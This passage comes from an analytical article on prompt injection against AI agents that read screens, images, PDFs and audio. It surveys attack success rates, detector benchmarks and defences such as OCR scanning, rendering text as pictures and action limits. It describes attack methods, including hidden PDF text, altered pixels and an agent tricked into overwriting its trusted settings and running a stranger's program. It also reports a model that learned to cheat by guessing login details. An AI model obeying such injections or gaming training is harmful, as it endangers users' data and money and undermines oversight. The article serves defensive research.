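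The same training makes an agent better at discounting instructions only if it includes some that the agent should ignore. Sansoterra and colleagues' results with image requests that never conflicted with the system message suggest that ordinary practice would not be enough. A developer who trained an agent only on websites without malicious instructions could therefore make it more useful but easier to attack, as in the third row of the invented example.

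An agent also has more trouble telling where an instruction comes from when it appears on a screen. Typed messages come with markers of their source, but a screenshot is one picture that may contain the user's own notes, a message from the operating system and an advertisement. If the agent gave everything in the picture the lowest rank, it couldn't carry out a list of tasks that the user had asked it to follow, but if it treated everything as the user's instructions, it would follow any instructions in the advertisement. It has to judge the source from the layout and context, which an attacker can imitate.

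Sansoterra and colleagues' only test of web agents is SafeArena, in which users ask an agent to carry out harmful tasks on websites. The untrained 8B model completed 26.0% of the harmful tasks, or 23.2% with a safety prompt. Text training lowered the rate to 20.0%, image training to 21.6% and mixed training to 18.0%. These gains are smaller than those on single pictures, and image training did no better than text training. The agents also completed only about 24% of harmless tasks, so they may have failed some harmful ones through lack of skill.

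Models can carry habits from screen-based training into other tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some simulated computer tasks used in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. Similar cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set, and Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training. An agent could similarly learn a general habit of obeying on-screen text, although this case did not involve injections.

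### Injection rates in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on its models' abilities and safety, break down injection success rates by environment, so they give some evidence about agents that use screens. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent used a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

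These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in later tests of this kind. With an independent 17.8% chance of success on every attempt, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 14 scenarios within 200 attempts. The chance of success must therefore have varied a lot between scenarios, and in three of them every attempt apparently failed.

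By September, attacks through screens succeeded much less often. Without the additional safeguards against injection, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, one in each of two scenarios. Anthropic did not use the same attack each time, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly, but the fall from 11 scenarios to 2 probably reflects real progress. Anthropic announced a newer version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

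The September card gives conflicting evidence on whether screens are still the weakest point. On 1,804 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools. But in a different Gray Swan test, in which a program searches for successful attacks, the success rate was 9.26% in coding and 0.07% in computer use.

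The second comparison is misleading, because different models answered most of the requests in the two tests. When Anthropic's safety classifiers block something that looks like dangerous cybersecurity work, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test, this happened to 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Attacks in that test succeeded only against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the computer use test, only 10% of requests went to Opus 4.8.

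Claude Sonnet 5 allows a fairer comparison because it answered all its own requests in the first coding test. The table shows its results without additional safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 5 | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attack program | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attack program | 19.47% | 40.30% |
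| Computer use | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Coding looks much safer than computer use against the earlier attack program, but much more dangerous against the stronger one. The difference between attack programs is larger than the difference between environments, so the rates do not show that either channel is safer in general. They also don't measure the modality gap, because the tasks, tools and attacks differ as well as the channel. To measure it, Anthropic would have to give an agent the same instruction in the same task, once as typed text and once in a screenshot.

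Anthropic's browser test has a similar problem. It covers 110 situations in which the agent encounters an attack in either a screenshot or a page's text, but Anthropic reports the combined results. Attackers had ten attempts at each situation, and 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards off. Most successes again came when older models stood in for Fable 5.1, which happened in about 16% of attempts. Roughly 12% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

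Results can also change when testers add new attacks. The Decoder reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success on Gray Swan's collection. In the September card, the Gray Swan figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison. In the browser test with 110 situations, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven without safeguards and in none with them.

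## Defences against instructions that arrive outside plain text

Models do not yet rank instructions reliably in every channel, so developers also put defences around them. Most of these check or change the content before the model reads it. Others limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

### Turning everything into text

The most obvious defence follows the approach Fumera and colleagues proposed for image spam. A program converts incoming content to text, using OCR for pictures, speech recognition for sound and text extraction for documents. A scanner then searches the text for instructions. If it finds any, the service can block the content, remove the passage or warn the user.

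This works only if the transcript contains the words that the model will act on. OCR may miss words that the model can read, as it did with the faint and warped text in DeepKeep's demonstration. Antipov explains that OCR matches shapes to expected characters, while a vision-language model interprets the picture more broadly and can handle poor contrast, noise and odd angles.

The transcript can also come from a different version of the content than the one the model receives. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that reads only a PDF's stored text may miss an instruction in the page's pixels, while one that uses only OCR may miss text hidden in the file. Which gap matters depends on what the model receives. If the service gives it the stored text, running OCR on the page may miss an instruction that reaches the model.

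Even perfect OCR can't catch attacks that contain no text, such as the pixel changes with which Yang and colleagues redirected other models about two-thirds of the time. When an attack does contain text, a scanner may transcribe it perfectly and still not recognise it as an attack. The hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz, for example, reads like homework.

### What scanners catch

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on attacks against agents that browse the web. They gave five text detectors the attackers' words directly, so their results show what a scanner could do with a perfect transcript. They gave five image detectors the pictures or screenshots. The best of these was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they asked whether a picture contained an injected instruction. They also combined the detectors in each group, flagging anything that at least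 one detector flagged.

| Attack | Text detectors combined | GPT-4o, from the picture | Image detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake form fields with instructions | 100% | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| Instructions in forum posts | 60.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Instructions in messages and web pages | 71–98% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Pop-ups padded with other text | 1.4% | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| Altered product pictures | 8–40% | 3.0% | 28.9% |
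| Altered pixels across a web page | – | 0% | 12.8% |
| Legitimate items wrongly flagged | 1.7% | 0.2% | 13.8% |

For the product pictures, the text was a caption that another model had written after looking at the altered picture.

The padded pop-ups show that turning a page into text can discard evidence. The padding obscured the instruction in the text, but a pop-up is conspicuous on the screen. The fake form fields were harder to notice on the screen than in the text, because the attackers had designed them to blend in with the page.

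No detector worked reliably against altered pixels. The combined image detectors flagged 12.8% of the altered web pages and 16.8% of legitimate screenshots, so a flag was not evidence of an attack.

The text detectors relied heavily on wording that sounded like a command. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the forum posts to avoid explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, the detection rate of one of the best detectors fell from 70% to 36%.

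False positives also add up. The combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of comments and similar passages, and a page in that part of the test had 6.7 of them on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a page is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%.

An agent that visited 20 such pages for one task would almost certainly run into at least one false alarm.

Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, asked a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to work out the purpose of each picture step by step. It caught 98.9% of 2,000 malicious images, compared with 88.3% for an OCR program with a list of suspicious phrases. Neither flagged any of 1,072 harmless images, but this was a weak test because 1,000 of them were photographs of yoga poses. A screenshot of a lecture on prompt injection would be a harder test. On typed text, the Gemini detector caught every attack but wrongly flagged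 30 of 120 harmless samples.

The OCR figure probably applies only to readable instructions. It is hard to reconcile with the source of the images, Liu and colleagues' collection, because more than half of the 2,022 malicious images there depend on pixel changes and contain no written instruction for OCR to find. Li and Li also mention 58 missed attacks, and 58 misses among the collection's 496 screenshots of fake form fields would give a detection rate of 88.3%.

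For altered web pages, Li and Li told the detector to check for unusual grain and colour separately from the words. This raised Gemini's detection rate from 66.2% to 99.8% and a Qwen model's from 10.2% to 67.0%. Again there were no false alarms, but the 500 harmless images came from the same set of mostly yoga photographs. Li and Li also told the detector that real websites have flat, clean colours, so it might well flag a legitimate page with a grainy photograph. A simpler detector that only measured noise flagged every harmless image.

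Neither study tested recordings.

### Scanning a picture and passing it on

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, tested defences on some of the leading models of spring 2026. They added a line of readable text to the top of a scanned document. The line was meant to make the model use a particular tool with exact details, such as a payment to a given account, when the user asked an ordinary question about the document. An attacking program revised the line up to 1,600 times per case. Chen and colleagues then added various defences and retested the finished images.

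| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| System message to treat pictures as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Picture blurred by shrinking and enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| OCR text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The scanner removed the injection from the OCR text, but this helped less than one might expect because the model also received the original picture, which still contained the instruction. Keeping the instruction in the transcript and marking everything as untrusted worked better on all three models, perhaps because this identified the words the model should distrust.

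A service could pass on only the cleaned text and withhold the picture. An instruction would then reach the model only if it remained in that text, but the model could no longer answer questions about a photograph, a chart or the layout of a form.

The rates in the table may understate how often a determined attacker would succeed, because Chen and colleagues did not adapt their pictures to the defences. Blurring worked well on GPT-5.5, for example, but an attacker who expected it could try larger letters.

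### Giving every reader the same version

Many of these attacks depend on the user, the scanner and the model receiving different things. A service can prevent this by giving all three the same version of the content. If it shrinks pictures for the model, it can scan the smaller version and show that version to the user. If it reads web pages, it can remove HTML comments and text that the page's styling hides.

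The service can delete invisible characters from typed text, keeping them only where the script needs them. Deleting them all would damage text in Persian and Hindi, and some emoji, which use them to control how neighbouring symbols join.

PDFs are harder to clean. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make a page differ from the text that software extracts. Eleven of them hide extra text, but others don't need any. For example, a PDF can attach replacement text to a visible word, a feature meant for copying and for blind readers. The page can then show "SAFE" while the extraction program returns "FRAUD". A filter that removes hidden text misses this because the word on the page is visible.

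Liu and Ming planted false statements instead of instructions and sent the files to seven commercial services. On each service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods got a planted statement or altered answer into the response. Neither appeared in 1,260 runs with unaltered copies.

Existing filters did little to stop hidden text. OpenDataLoader, an extraction program with protection against prompt injection, removed tiny text and switched-off layers but let through eight of the eleven kinds of hidden text. The Kimi service removed most hidden paragraphs but usually failed to remove hidden text that was only a few characters added to a visible line.

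A more thorough solution is to render each page as an image and give the model only the image. Text that doesn't appear on the page then never reaches the model. Google's Gemini web chat seemed to work this way, since none of the 25 methods succeeded in documents of up to 80 pages. In a 120-page document with the attack on the last page, 21 succeeded. Liu and Ming infer that the service had switched to extracting text, possibly to save money. The user got no sign of the change, and an attacker can easily add 100 pages to a document.

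Protection depended on the software around the model as well as on the model itself, as it did with the coding tools that read Ghostcommit's picture. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 of the methods through OpenAI's own service and to 17 through Microsoft's.

Another approach is to compare a document's stored text with what is visible on the page and raise an alarm if they differ. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first searches the stored text for anything resembling any of ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review. It then renders the part of the page containing each match and runs OCR on it to check whether the words are visible. It therefore does not flag a paper that openly discusses prompt injection.

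PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding text. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, or about 0.09%, all because OCR had failed to read visible text. OCR also sometimes read almost-white text that no person would notice, which made the hidden words count as visible, so Murray had the tool blur faint areas before running OCR.

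The list of phrases makes PhantomLint fast but narrow. Howard's algebra problem resembles none of them, so the tool would probably never check whether it was visible. Comparing all the text would catch it but take longer. Liu and Ming report that drawing and reading an academic paper took more than 20 seconds on average, while their own scanner, which only examines how the file is built, took less than 0.3 seconds. Its rules flagged all 25 methods they were designed to flag, but they also found suspicious fonts in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers. The scanner is therefore more useful for choosing which documents need a full comparison than for blocking documents.

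A service also has to decide how to handle a mismatch. Claude detected the hidden problem in Howard's quiz, but this didn't help because there was no rule that hidden content doesn't count.

A visible attack can succeed even when every version matches, because an agent may read hundreds of pages that its user never looks at. Altered pixels are also the same for everyone, but they affect the model differently than they affect a person.

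### Turning text into a picture

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called Pictionary, which relies on the modality gap they measured. It turns all untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, while the system message and the user's request stay as text. This defensive use of modality shifting keeps the untrusted content readable but makes the model less likely to obey it.

The software draws every document and tool result as a picture of plain black text on a white background, because it usually can't identify which content an attacker controls. This defence doesn't require a scanner to recognise the attack or the developer to retrain the model.

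Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in simulated bank, e-mail, travel and chat accounts. They first used seven fixed attacks. For a harder test on the banking tasks, they used one program that learned short additions to an attack and another that searched for entirely new attacks. They also paid seven experts, who spent 144 hours trying to break four of the models. All these attackers had access to the agent's responses and could design attacks specifically for pictures.

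Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks and tried each one, in both typed and drawn form, on six models. They counted a case as broken if any attack succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attacks, typed | Fixed attacks, drawn | Pooled attacks, typed | Pooled attacks, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
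| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6% | 0% | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8% | 22.3% | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% | 23.8% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100% | 97.8% |

Against adaptive attacks, Pictionary made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Tests with fixed attacks had suggested that it would halve Gemini's rate, so such tests can be very misleading.

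The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is also tiny. The drop for each is about one case, and because the test had at most 45 cases per model, one case is more than two percentage points. Pictionary seems to help most with models that often obey typed injections but rarely obey drawn ones.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the 97.6% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 after adding a system message that told it to act without asking for clarification. With the default message, no attack succeeded in the trials they report, and the model often put off payments when the details were unclear.

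In a separate comparison on three models, three attacks got past Pictionary in 3.6% of cases. A program that rewrote documents to remove injections let through 12.5% to 32.1%, and two other defences did much worse. But the attackers had not tuned their attacks to each defence.

The pooled results don't put an upper limit on what drawn attacks can achieve. Chen and colleagues reached a 47% success rate on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with instructions in pictures, although on different tasks. Their attacker controlled the whole picture, including the size and position of the text. Moving the text away from the top of the picture cut success on these two models to at most 18%, and making it very small cut success to 5–7%. Under Pictionary, the service chooses the font and layout, so an attacker has less control over how the instruction looks.

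Pictionary can also turn untrusted text into speech. Zhang and colleagues used this to measure the gap for sound, and attacks became much less successful on both models they tested. Under attack, GPT-Audio-Mini's share of correct answers about the documents fell from 100% to 91.3%, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's rose from 82.1% to 93.4%. They present the audio version as a proof of concept because generating speech adds delay and cost and limits document length.

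### What drawing the text costs

An agent that reads text from pictures sometimes misreads it, and in some tasks a small error causes a failure. In a test on 100 real programming problems, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57% when they read from pictures. To edit a program, the agent has to quote the existing line exactly, so one wrong character makes the edit fail. Such failures rose from 0.8% to 37.4% of Haiku's edits, although it could try again. Kimi-K2.6 also had more failed edits, but its success rate stayed at 65%.

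Success on customer-service tasks fell much less, by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on the three models tested. On AgentDojo under attack, the change in success on the user's own task ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved, apparently because attacks that arrived as pictures disrupted the format of its answers less.

The misreadings most likely to cause harm involve long numbers. On AgentDojo pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 99.4% of all words but only 92.7% of those containing digits or forming part of an address. It tended to miscount long runs of similar digits, such as those in account numbers. Such an error could send a user's legitimate payment to the wrong account. It can also make an attack fail, so the defence looks somewhat more effective than it is. When Zhang and colleagues counted attempted attacks with wrong details as successes, the success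 rates for drawn attacks rose by up to 6.2 points.

Companies usually charge more to process a picture than to process the text in it. In the programming and customer-service tests, Pictionary raised the cost of a task by 26% to 55%.

Pictionary gives no protection when the attack is already a picture, as when an agent works from screenshots or opens a scanned letter or DeepKeep's blank-looking image. It may also become less effective if training on screenshots narrows the modality gap.

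### Limiting what an agent can do

A limit on an agent's actions works the same way whether the instruction arrived as text, a picture or sound, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the attack. The simplest limit is to require the user's approval before an agent that has read outside content can spend money, send data or change its own settings. The SEC's trading suspensions had a similar advantage, since they made stock spam less profitable whatever form it took.

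Antipov recommends access rules, activity logs and confirmation of risky operations against attacks like DeepKeep's. A request to approve the extra administrator account would have revealed that attack to the user.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that builds such limits into the agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted content and supplies only the values the program asks for, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

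Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in a colleague's latest e-mail, and the e-mail also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, so the instruction has no effect. If the attacker instead plants a false address for the notes, the program may use it. But the software records that the address came from an e-mail, and a rule can require the user to confirm it. The same separation would work for an instruction in a picture, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker misled the second model.

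Zhang and colleagues note that these designs can offer stronger guarantees than other defences, sometimes with proofs, but take a lot of work to build into a product. They also suit some tasks better than others. For example, if the user asks an agent to work through a to-do list on a web page, nobody can write the program before reading the list.

Limits on actions also do not ensure that the agent tells the user the truth. A hidden instruction could still make it describe a phishing e-mail as urgent and genuine, as in the campaign that Barracuda found. Even when payments need the user's approval, the user may approve one to the wrong account if the invoice looks right. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the requests.

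### The cost of one miss

A spam filter can miss some attacks without much harm to the recipient. If it receives 1,000 spams and catches 99% of them, the recipient can delete the other ten in about ten seconds. Some spam, particularly phishing, does more harm, but only if the recipient falls for it.

If a scanner catches 99% of 1,000 hidden instructions, ten reach the agent. If the agent has a 3% chance of obeying each one, about the average in Gray Swan's contest, and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 26% of the time. An attacker could then steal an inbox or trigger an irreversible bank payment without having to fool a person.

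One missed attack can also make later ones easier. Chen and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and can connect to a public chat channel. A stranger in the channel sent one picture and one text message, and the agent overwrote a settings file that it loads as trusted instructions each time it starts. A later message got it to download and run the stranger's program.

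In a simulation of the same set-up, typed messages alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a picture added, the success rates were 90% against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule against changing settings at a stranger's request would have stopped these attacks, even if the model had followed all of the stranger's instructions.

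These costs also change how cautious a scanner should be. In Androutsopoulos and colleagues' formula, the threshold λ is the cost of a wrong block divided by the cost of a miss, and for mail it is usually well above 1. For an agent, suppose a needless interruption costs the user $1 worth of time and a successful attack costs $5,000. If the agent obeys 3% of the malicious instructions that reach it, an average miss costs $150, so λ is 1/150 and the scanner should stop anything with more than about a 0.7% chance of being an attack.

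A scanner that strict would interrupt the user very often. Even the combined text detectors that Liu and colleagues tested raised false alarms on 15.5% of harmless pages, which would stop an agent about 155 times in 1,000 such pages. If the agent made five payments while reading those pages, a rule that the user must approve every payment would interrupt the user only five times.
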